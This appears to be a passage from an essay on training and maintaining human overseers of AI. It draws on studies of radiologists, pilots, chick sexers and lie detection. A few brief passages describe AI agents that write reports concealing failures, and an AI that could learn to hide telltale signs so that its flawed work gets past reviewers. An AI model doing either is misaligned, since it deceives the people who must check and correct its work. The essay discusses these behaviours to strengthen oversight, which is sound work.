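| Earlier image, no visible sign | 0.56 | 0.2 |

The effect in the last row is real but very small. Of the 23 readers, 20 scored above 0.5, and the result held when Brennan and colleagues removed the two most suspicious-looking images. But a reader with a d′ of 0.2 and a neutral threshold would flag 54% of the women who later develop cancer and 46% of those who do not. Readers can tell very little about any one woman from this signal alone, but it could help researchers identify women at higher risk if they found a way to strengthen it.

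Raat and colleagues found the same weak signal under less favourable conditions. The earlier images in their set happened to show less dense tissue than the normal ones, and untrained students rated them safer than the normal ones. Radiologists rated them more suspicious, so they must have been responding to something other than density.

### How far a radiologist can trust a first impression

All of these results are averages over many images and readers. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reader gets the same impression from the same image twice. They had 39 readers rate 160 mammograms after seeing each for half a second, then again at least a month later. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical ratings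 and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The median correlation between a reader's ratings in the first and second rounds was 0.52. Only 13 of the 39 readers reached 0.6, which researchers often treat as the minimum for a reliable measure. The correlation between different readers was 0.31. Yet the readers were about as accurate in both rounds, with an average AUC for cancers of 0.73 in the first and 0.72 in the second. A reader may therefore catch about as many cancers each time, but partly different ones.

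Much of this inconsistency is random and averages out across readers. The average rating of all 39 readers correlated at 0.96 between the two rounds. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average of k readers as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between single readers. With r at 0.31, the average of ten readers would have a reliability of about 0.82. Ten glances still take little time, so pooling them might be worthwhile, although averaging cannot remove errors that the readers share.

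High ratings were also much more informative than low ones. A quarter of the images showed current cancers and a quarter were normal, so 20 images picked at random would include about 5 of each. On average, the 20 images that a reader rated most suspicious included 11 cancers and only 2 normal images. The 20 rated least suspicious still included 5 cancers and 4 normal images, about the same as a random pick. These cancers were harder than most, since one of the two radiologists who originally read each case had missed the cancer. Even so, Gandomkar and colleagues advise radiologists to take a strong impression of abnormality seriously and to keep searching when they have none.

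Radiologists also can't reliably locate an abnormality from a first impression. In experiments by Evans and colleagues, they did no better than chance. This seems to conflict with the two-stage account, in which the first impression guides the eye. However, *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* found that a briefly shown chest X-ray with a nodule on one side did shift radiologists' attention. Raat and colleagues treat these as two kinds of information, one that points to likely locations and one that gives only a vague sense that the patient may be ill. An overseer with only the vague sense would know that a piece of work deserved a closer look but not where to look, so they would still have to search all of it.

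In earlier work by Gandomkar's group, radiologists' accuracy after half a second did not correlate with their accuracy in ordinary reading. The two kinds of reading may draw on partly different evidence. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* compared 19 radiologists' half-second ratings with their ordinary readings of the same 60 cases, and concluded that the glance adds evidence that detailed inspection does not capture. If so, recording a radiologist's first impression could be useful even when she goes on to read the whole image.

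### Unexpected and rare findings

Guided search can also cause experts to miss things they aren't looking for. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked radiologists to look for nodules in CT scans of the lung. They had added a picture of a gorilla to a few of the cross-sections that make up the scans. Only 4 of the 24 radiologists noticed it. None of the untrained participants did, so expertise may have helped a little.

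*Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews five radiology studies of this kind. Some of them used findings that matter to a patient, such as a large mass in the breast, instead of a gorilla that radiologists have no reason to look for. Expertise does not always protect against inattentional blindness, and *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can make it worse. *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* also found that radiologists could look at an abnormality for long enough to recognise it and still fail to detect it.

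People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search for an object that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of displays. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases there had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the hospital's radiologists had missed 30% in the clinic. All six found 7 of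 the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The usual explanation is that people require stronger evidence before they report something rare, which should reduce false alarms as well as hits. The false-alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. If only the threshold had changed, the clinic rate should have been about 10%. The hit and false-alarm rates give a d′, a measure of sensitivity, of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, so the radiologists may also have been less sensitive in the clinic. But there were only 50 healthy cases, and the clinic figures combine 14 people with different thresholds, which by itself can lower d′. The clinic also differed from the laboratory in ways other than how common cancer was. Whatever the cause, an overseer whose AI rarely makes mistakes may miss a larger share of them, and that share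 could grow as the AI improves.

### Sorting 1,000 images at a glance

Suppose 5 of 1,000 mammograms show cancer. (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the real figure in North America as three or four per 1,000 women screened.) A radiologist glances at each mammogram and flags the suspicious ones. If her d′ is 1 and her threshold is exactly halfway between the average normal image and the average cancer, the threshold is half a standard deviation from each average, so she flags 69% of the cancers and 31% of the normal images.

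That comes to about 310 flagged images, of which 3.5 show cancer and 307 are normal. Only about 1.1% of the flagged images show cancer, so she would be wrong nearly every time if she treated a flag as a diagnosis. But that is more than twice the 0.5% rate in the full set. If she has time to read only 310 images carefully, she would come across 3.5 cancers by reading the flagged ones, compared with 1.6 by choosing at random. She would still miss the 31% of cancers that she didn't flag.

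The radiologist can miss fewer cancers by flagging more images at a glance, but then she has more images to read carefully. The table assumes that she finds every cancer in the images she reads carefully.

| Share of cancers found | Images to read if chosen at random | Images to read if chosen at a glance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 690 | 310 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 800 | 439 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 950 | 742 | 1.3 |
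| 99% | 990 | 908 | 1.1 |

The ratio works like a multiplier for careful reading, but this benefit nearly disappears when the radiologist has to find almost every cancer. At a d′ of 1, the images of women with and without cancer overlap so much that she can safely rule out very few. The real figures for high shares of cancers found may be even worse, since the least suspicious images in Gandomkar and colleagues' experiment contained as many cancers as a random selection would.

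Glancing also takes time. Brennan and colleagues' readers needed 25 to 40 minutes to rate 200 images, so 1,000 would take two to three hours. Raat and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which radiologists spent 33 seconds on each case. If each case counts as one image, reading 800 images chosen at random at that speed takes 7.3 hours, while sorting all 1,000 and reading 439 takes between 6 and 7.4 hours. Sorting therefore saves little or nothing at that speed, but in routine clinical work, where a case takes a little over two minutes, it would save about a third of the time. Glancing is most useful when careful reading is slow, as it usually is for a large piece of code.

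A trained glance can therefore help a radiologist choose which images to read first, especially when she cannot read them all. But it is a poor basis for deciding whether an image is healthy, because nearly all the images she flags are healthy and she misses some that show disease.

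## Trained monitoring: pilots, instruments and unexpected events

Of the experts psychologists have studied closely, pilots probably have the job most similar to overseeing an AI agent. On an airliner, the autopilot does most of the flying while the pilots watch the instruments and take over if something goes wrong. Unlike a radiologist reading a mammogram, they monitor a process that keeps changing.

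### How expert pilots read instruments

A light aircraft typically has six primary instruments, which show its airspeed, tilt, altitude, rate of climb, heading and rate of turn. A pilot can look directly at only one at a time, so she has to decide which to look at, for how long, and when to check it again.

In *Visual Scanning and Pilot Expertise*, Bellenkes, Wickens and Kramer (1997) recorded where 12 novice and 12 expert pilots looked as they flew a simulated route. Its seven segments required various combinations of changes in heading, altitude and airspeed. The experts looked at most instruments more briefly but more often, and they adapted their scanning more readily when the task changed. They controlled altitude and airspeed better than the novices, but not heading. They controlled altitude better because they put more of their effort into it.

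The experts also had a better mental model of how the readings affect and predict one another. For example, raising the nose makes an aircraft climb but also slows it down unless the pilot adds power. A pilot climbing at 500 feet a minute with 200 feet to go will reach her target altitude in 24 seconds. If she knows this, she can check other instruments and return to the altimeter shortly before then. She also knows what each reading should be when she returns, so she needs only a quick look to confirm it.

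Pilots are also better at finding faults. In one experiment, 24 pilots and 26 non-pilots watched video clips of a cockpit and looked for malfunctioning instruments. The pilots found more of them, looked at each instrument more briefly and moved between instruments more often. They also spent longer looking at the spaces between instruments, perhaps because they could use peripheral vision to take in several instruments at once, as radiologists seem to do with features of an X-ray. Copying a pilot's eye movements wouldn't necessarily help a beginner find more faults, because a short look is useful only to someone who already knows what the reading should be.

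Scanning skill may not transfer well to other material either. In another experiment, instructor pilots were initially no faster than student pilots or university students on an unfamiliar scanning task, but over eight sessions only the instructors became steadily faster. Their experience may have helped them learn what to look for.

### Training perception in a few hours

Pilots usually take hundreds of hours of flying to learn to read instruments quickly. In *Perceptual Learning Modules in Flight Training*, Kellman and Kaiser (1994) tested whether people could learn this skill much faster by practising only the perceptual part of the task. They compared people who had never flown with pilots who had 500 to 2,500 hours of experience.

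In one module, trainees saw a picture of the six instruments and pressed one of seven keys as quickly as they could. Six keys stood for normal situations, such as a level turn or a straight climb, and the seventh for instruments that contradicted one another. In the other module, trainees watched 20 seconds of video filmed from an aircraft and chose the aircraft's location from three places on a chart.

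| | Reading instruments | Finding a location |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 non-pilots, 4 pilots | 8 non-pilots, 4 pilots |
| Practice | 216 displays in about an hour | 180 clips in two sessions of 1.5 hours |
| Fall in non-pilots' response time | 55% | 59% |
| Fall in pilots' response time | 58% | 61% |
| Trained non-pilots' accuracy, compared with pilots before training | About the same | Higher |
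| Trained non-pilots' speed, compared with pilots before training | Faster | Perhaps slightly faster |

The pilots read the instruments almost perfectly from the start, and the non-pilots came close to perfect accuracy after about an hour. On the location task, four other non-pilots did only the first and last 20 problems. Their accuracy did not improve, so the practice in between seems to have mattered.

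To recognise a climbing turn, a beginner has to read the dials one by one and hold the readings in working memory while she combines them. The details vary from one example to the next, but the relations that define a climbing turn stay the same, and she gradually learns to pick out the features that matter and ignore the rest. With more practice she sees the relation between several dials as a single pattern, much as a chess master sees a castled king with its pawns. Eventually she recognises the pattern with little effort, which leaves more attention for other tasks.

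Kellman and Kaiser say that nobody understands the mechanism in detail, but that exposure to the right kind of variation often seems to be enough. After each block of 24 displays, their instrument trainees learned only their average time and how many answers were right, not which ones. But they had been briefly taught what each instrument should show, so they could partly check their own answers. Verbal advice seemed to add little. On the location task, four of the non-pilots received the kind of tips flying instructors give, such as relying on motorways and lakes rather than small roads. They did no better than the four who received none, although only a large difference would show up in groups this small.

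Someone who needs 45% of her original time can classify about 2.2 times as many displays in an hour (1/0.45). Across both modules and both groups, throughput rose by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6. Accuracy rose or stayed high, so the increase is a multiplier in the sense defined earlier, though only for a very narrow task.

Some of this gain may have little to do with reading instruments. An hour of practice also more than halved the response times of the pilots, who already knew the instruments well. They were probably getting used to the pictures, which showed moving needles as arrows, and to answering quickly. The non-pilots presumably benefited in the same way.

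It also makes the comparison between trained non-pilots and untrained pilots somewhat unfair, because the pilots were new to the module. On the instrument task, if the pilots' starting time counts as 1, the non-pilots' time fell from about 2 to 0.9 and the pilots' from 1 to about 0.4. The trained non-pilots therefore caught up with the untrained pilots, but not with the trained ones. Kellman and Kaiser did not test whether the gains carried over to a real aircraft, where a pilot has to do several things at once.

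This kind of training could be especially useful for rare faults. Kellman and Kaiser point out that pilots see too few instrument failures in flight to learn to recognise them automatically. If all seven situations were equally common in the module, each trainee saw about 31 contradictory panels in an hour, which is probably more than most pilots see in a career.

Kellman and Massey (2013) argue in *Perceptual Learning, Cognition, and Expertise* that perceptual learning also plays a large part in abstract and symbolic tasks. If so, reviewers might learn to spot common faults in code by classifying hundreds of short examples. Whoever designs the exercises would have to know in advance which faults to include.

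### Rehearsed and unannounced emergencies

Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well pilots' emergency training works when an emergency unfolds differently from those they practised. They gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a realistic simulator, such as an engine failure, a sudden change in the wind, or a stall, in which the wings lose lift. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in their training. But the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways they had not practised.

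Casner's explanation was that pilots in a drill know what is coming and when. Geven added that they rarely practise recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. These problems differ, since an emergency can be unexpected even if it looks exactly as it did in training. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, kept the emergency the same and changed only what the pilots expected. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, first practised recovering from stalls. Each then went through the same stall twice, in a simulator that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Before one stall, the researchers told the pilot it would happen at a certain landmark. Before the other, they led him to believe that the stall exercises were over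 and he was about to experience some sensory illusions. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first. The table shows how many pilots carried out each part of the recovery procedure correctly.

| Part of the procedure | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off automatic thrust before using the other controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
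| Push down firmly enough, and for long enough, to avoid a second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The largest difference was in the most important step, pushing the nose down to end the stall. The number of pilots who began with it fell from 16 when prepared to 6 when surprised. No pilot followed more of the procedure when surprised than when prepared. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, partly because the researchers distracted the pilots by asking them to rate their motion sickness just as the surprise stall began.

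All the pilots recovered safely both times, and they lost only about 190 feet more altitude when surprised. Many also made mistakes when they knew the stall was coming, so their practice had not made them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that more thorough training might have protected them from the effect of surprise.

Researchers distinguish surprise from startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes startle as a fast physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what she perceives, and she has to change her understanding of the situation to resolve it. Surprise can happen without startle, for example when automation fails subtly or an expected event does not happen.

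Landman and colleagues' pilots reported more of both in the surprise condition, but their anxiety and heart rate were not reliably higher than in the other condition. One pilot explained that he had a different mental image of the task and had to switch. The pilots' main difficulty may therefore have been thinking about the wrong situation rather than being too stressed to think.

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, measured startle and surprise separately. Twenty-six pilots dealt with events such as a lightning strike or a blank display while classifying spoken numbers as odd or even. Pilots who felt more startled responded to the numbers more slowly, but surprise had no significant effect. This suggests that surprise does not always slow thinking in general, although a surprised person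 may still be thinking about the wrong problem. An overseer reading code at a desk is unlikely to be startled, but she could easily be surprised, particularly if the AI's work has been sound for a long time.

### Unpredictable and varied practice

Landman's group later tested whether a different kind of practice would prepare pilots better. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour in a simulator learning to handle engine and rudder failures in a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. When one engine fails, the other's thrust pushes the aircraft to one side, and the pilot has to counteract this with the controls. The controls become less effective as the aircraft slows, so a pilot who uses too much power at low speed can lose control.

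Ten of the pilots practised in a predictable way. The researchers told them what would fail and how to respond, and the pilots repeated each failure several times before moving on to the next. The other ten practised the same kinds of failure in mixed order, and the timing, the wind and the side of the failure varied. They were told only that something would go wrong, and the researchers explained each new failure after the pilots had tried to deal with it. These pilots took longer to identify the failures during practice than the first ten.

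The final test took place at a different airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder became much less effective. Both groups had practised each failure separately, but neither had practised the landing that the two failures together required. The pilot had to land at a higher speed than usual, or use little power and descend more steeply. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group added power when the controls stopped responding, which made the problem worse.

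The varied group seem to have done better because they understood how power, speed and control were connected. With one engine at full power, the controls could not hold the aircraft straight below 80 knots. When the varied group slowed to that speed, they were using an average of 19% of the working engine's power, compared with 56% in the other group. The varied group did not identify the failures reliably faster in this test.

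But varied practice did not clearly help with a different kind of problem, an airspeed indicator that gradually became inaccurate. All the pilots faced this fault before the final test. The varied group identified it in 118 seconds on average and the predictable group in 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The pilots were also tested shortly after they practised, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit of varied practice lasts.

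Long experience with abnormal flights may help too. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events*, compared small groups of airline pilots and test pilots, whose job includes flying under unusual conditions. Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* reports that the airline pilots took nearly twice as long as the test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings. But the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how much they fly by hand, and hand-flying skill can decline when the autopilot does most of the flying.

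### Recognising a fault and working one out

A pilot who has rehearsed an engine failure can quickly recognise one and recall what to do, but only if the situation is similar enough to what she has practised and she is ready to see it that way. Otherwise she has to work out what is happening, using her knowledge of how the aircraft works to think of possible causes and then checking them against the evidence. In the varied-practice experiment, pilots who identified the failing engine, which they had practised, took about 20 seconds, while those who identified the faulty airspeed indicator took about two minutes. To be sure the indicator was wrong, they had to compare it with other evidence, such as the aircraft's pitch, its speed over the ground and how well the controls responded.

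An overseer of AI needs to recognize routine faults, such as deleting a file still in use. If a reviewer has seen this mistake in many programs, she may notice it quickly and save her attention for the rest of the change. Rapid classification exercises could help her learn such patterns, and the pilots' results suggest the examples should vary in form and come without warning.

To catch novel faults, an overseer needs to understand the AI's work well enough to tell when it does something it should not and to investigate why. Varied practice may help her when a new fault combines familiar problems, as it helped the pilots whose engine and rudder failed on the same flight. It is less likely to help with a fault that works in an entirely different way.

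An overseer may also lack the warning those pilots had. The pilots all noticed that the aircraft was becoming harder to control, so they knew they had a problem. A program with a novel fault may run normally and pass its tests, which gives a reviewer no reason to look further.

Rehearsing known faults may also become less useful as automation improves. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that modern aircraft can get into too many states for checklists to cover. They expect surprising events to become rarer and more unlike one another as automation gets better at preventing the common ones. If AI systems improve in the same way, a growing share of the remaining faults will be ones no overseer has practised.

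## The conditions in which expertise forms and is lost

Radiologists and pilots improve with practice, but some other professionals work for decades without getting much better at parts of their job. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about experts, tried to work out why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they asked when other people should trust a professional's intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, run through it in their minds and act on it, often with good results. Kahneman had studied the errors of confident people, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training, and he still felt sure he could tell who would do well after the training school's results showed that his predictions were almost worthless.

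Kahneman and Klein found that they mostly agreed. They adopted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, where something in a situation brings a stored pattern to mind. For that to work, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what is happening or will happen next. The person must also learn these cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

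Cues can be valid even when they leave the outcome uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their judgement still improves their chances. Some fields have almost no valid cues to learn. Philip Tetlock found that political experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the events they were forecasting are too complex for anyone to predict.

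Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. He found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. The successful groups tended to have repetitive tasks, predictable problems and good feedback, and they mostly judged things rather than human behaviour.

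Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. People have trouble noticing it in themselves, because a wrong intuition can feel just like a right one. An overseer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that she can find faults, even if she is an excellent programmer.

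### A cue that takes a minute to learn

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after they hatch, because the males cost money to feed and lay no eggs. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent and looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. The five professionals they interviewed had needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best.

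These sexers had excellent feedback. Experts checked the trainees' work, and colleagues who disagreed about a chick cut it open to find out its sex. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each bird sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer with 95% accuracy would have owed the hatchery $8 for every thousand birds.

Irving Biederman had looked at published pictures of the bump on and off for almost twenty years without seeing how the sexes differed. He and Margaret Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bump bulges in males and is flat or hollow in females. They put this on a sheet that took about a minute to read, and asked beginners to classify 18 pictures before and after reading it. The last column of the table adjusts for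 how common each type of chick is.

| Group | Correct, all pictures counted equally | Correct, weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Beginners after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Beginners who took the test twice without the sheet did not improve. The instructed beginners also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between their accuracy on each picture and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that both groups were now using much the same cue.

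This does not mean that a minute's reading can replace years of practice. The pictures included many rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press on the bump to see how its shape changes. Biederman and Shiffrar doubt that their trainees would match professionals at work. The simple cue also fails on some rare types, which professionals spend years learning. Improving from 95% accuracy to professionals' best average of 99.4% takes far longer than reaching 95%, but it reduces the errors in 1,000 birds from 50 to 6. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could speed up that improvement.

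None of the sexers remembered seeing simple diagrams of the cue during training, so experts may know more than they teach. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but could not at first explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs they used, some of which were new to the medical literature. This work led to a course for new nurses. Interviews with the best reviewers of AI work might produce similar training material.

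### Why training barely helps people detect lies

People correctly tell lies from truth only about 54% of the time, and professionals who do it routinely are hardly better. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 experiments comparing trained people with untrained ones. Training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations on average, which would put a typical trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people. The gain was 0.20 in unpublished experiments and 0.37 in published ones, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

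Feedback alone did little to improve lie detection. People who learned only whether each judgement was right improved by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for those trained in cues from behaviour or voice and 0.65 for those trained in cues from what the speaker said. By contrast, most of the beginners who practised judging mammograms improved when they learned only whether each image was normal. Mammograms probably contain a stronger signal than a liar's behaviour does, which would make the same kind of feedback more useful.

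*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 88 behavioural cues in which the median cue differed between liars and truth-tellers by only 0.10 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped by 96%. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) also attributes people's poor accuracy at detecting lies mainly to weak cues, since people rarely rely on the wrong ones.

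The amount of detail in an account seems to be a more useful cue, since true accounts tend to contain more of it. Verschuere and colleagues found that people did no better than chance when they judged honesty however they liked, but beat chance when they rated only how detailed an account was. In two studies, people who used this cue alone were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for people who combined several cues.

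As with the chicks, a short instruction about where to look helped more than general experience. The improvement was smaller because the cue is less dependable, and *Lessons From Pinocchio* warns that published estimates of such cues may be greatly inflated. Unlike a chick, a liar who knows about the cue can also alter it, by inventing more details. An AI might similarly learn to remove telltale signs from its work if its training rewards getting past reviewers.

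### Whether AI faults have recognisable forms

Some AI faults recur. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that call a tool with the wrong settings, invent tools that do not exist, or write reports that conceal a failure. A reviewer can learn to compare the agent's report with the record of what it did. But people also rely on poor cues, such as fluent writing or the presence of citations. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct because it passed its tests.

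Code review is more like sexing chicks than detecting lies in that the reviewer can find dependable evidence. If she wonders whether a file is still in use, she can search the program for references to it, though they may be thousands of lines away. A listener usually has no such way to check a stranger's story on the spot.

If a cue is this clear, however, software may be able to check for it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that a computer can make a fully specified decision faster and more accurately than a person. Automatic checks would then catch the faults with simple cues and leave overseers with those that are harder to learn to recognise. Experts could still find new cues first, as the nurses caring for newborns did when they recognised patterns that nobody had yet written down, and software could check for them later. Experts would also still need to judge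 matters that are difficult to specify, such as whether a design suits the project.

Overseers' expertise is also likely to be fractionated, meaning that they are skilled at some parts of the job but not others. A reviewer who quickly spots ordinary programming errors may be no better than a beginner at noticing faulty work that an AI has made to look sound, much as a skilled auditor may miss fraud. A multiplier measured on one kind of fault is therefore weak evidence of the multiplier for another.

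### Learning which approvals were wrong

Feedback is a more serious problem for overseers. A reviewer may find out within hours that a change she approved has crashed the program, but a security flaw can stay hidden for years. She rarely learns that a change she rejected was sound, because nobody uses it. As a result, her record can look good to her only because nobody has checked her decisions.

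Kahneman and Klein use the term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lessons from feedback. Their example is an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue, without washing his hands in between, and so spread the disease and made his predictions seem correct. A reviewer who trusts an AI could face a milder version of this problem if she reads its work less carefully, finds fewer faults and takes this as a reason to trust it more.

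One remedy is to plant known faults in the work a reviewer checks and tell her soon afterwards whether she caught them. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. For example, a reviewer who reads 150 AI-written changes a week, of which 2% are faulty, and catches 80% of the faults would miss about 30 faults in a 50-week year, and many of them might never be discovered. If one in 20 of the changes she read contained a planted fault, she would get prompt feedback on about 375 faults a year and spend only 5% of her reviewing time on them. The planted faults would also raise the share of faulty changes from 2% to about 7%, which may help because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

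Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planted faults can avoid this problem if the reviewer learns at once which faults were planted, because she then knows the AI did not make them. The team must also remove every planted fault before the change goes into use.

Making the planted faults realistic is harder. A reviewer might learn to recognise the style of whoever wrote them, or become good at finding only the types that person thought of. Real faults that the team later discovered in past AI work would be better material. But even these don't include faults that nobody has discovered, so a reviewer can score well on the planted faults and still miss an entire category of real ones.

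### Learning about a system that keeps changing

AI companies now release new models every few months. Gaube and colleagues list shorter development cycles among the difficulties for oversight, along with model drift, a change in a system's performance over time. The chick sexers needed about 2.4 months to become good and 3.3 years on average to reach their best. If an overseer took as long to learn an AI's typical faults and a new model arrived every four months, she would have time to become good at overseeing each model, but it would be replaced long before she reached her best.

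How much expertise a reviewer loses when the model changes depends on how much of it concerns the model. Much of what she knows is about programs and still applies, since deleting a file that is still in use causes the same trouble whichever model wrote the code. Other knowledge is specific to a generation of AI, such as cues like a model's habit of inventing function names or the visual flaws that people learn to look for in AI-generated faces. These cues can disappear with the next release, and an overseer who still treats their absence as a sign of quality may do worse than someone who never learned them.

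A team could test its reviewers on a sample of each new model's known faults and retrain them where their accuracy has dropped. The chick sexing result suggests that this retraining can be short if someone has already found a good cue. But people first have to find the new model's faults, and until then the reviewers may be working with outdated expectations.

Better models can also make learning harder, because fewer faults mean fewer examples and less practice unless someone supplies them deliberately. Bainbridge similarly suggested that the most successful industrial automation may need the greatest investment in operator training.

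### How automation weakens skills

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industries such as chemical production, where automatic controls had taken over routine work and operators were expected to watch and step in when something went wrong. Stepping in requires skills that fade when operators no longer use them every day. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet an emergency demands more skill than normal operation, since something has already gone wrong.

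She noted that many operators of automated plants had once controlled them by hand, and were relying on skills that the next generation would have no chance to acquire. Today's senior programmers are in a similar position, since they learned by writing the kind of code they now review.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She also calls it an impossible task for a person to judge the decisions of a computer that the company installed because human judgement was not good enough. Her claim may be too strong for some AI work, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, but it applies where the overseer has no independent way to check.

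Later research suggests some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Werfelman reports in *Use It or Lose It* (2015) that the pilots' instrument scanning and manual control remained strong, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

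The pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks, so staying engaged may help preserve the skills involved. But the experiment did not follow the same pilots over time, so it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost. If the pattern holds for code review, an overseer might still read code fluently while losing her grasp of how its parts fit together, and she would then find it harder to notice her own decline.

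For a more direct comparison from medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of 6 percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points.

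The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. Differences between the patients, or changes in workload, could account for some of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill developed over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less actively without it. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

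AI can also keep people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish the programming tasks reliably faster, and on a quiz taken afterwards without AI they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill an overseer needs most.

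Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random, so the assistant very likely caused the difference. But the quiz came straight after a short task, so it does not measure the effects of months of work. Some AI users also scored well, especially those who asked the assistant to explain ideas or asked questions about the code it gave them. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

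Regular practice without AI is the obvious precaution. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them a simulator. She added that no simulator can include unknown faults, so training should also teach general strategies for finding out what is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that organisations rotate overseers and protect their skills in the field they oversee.

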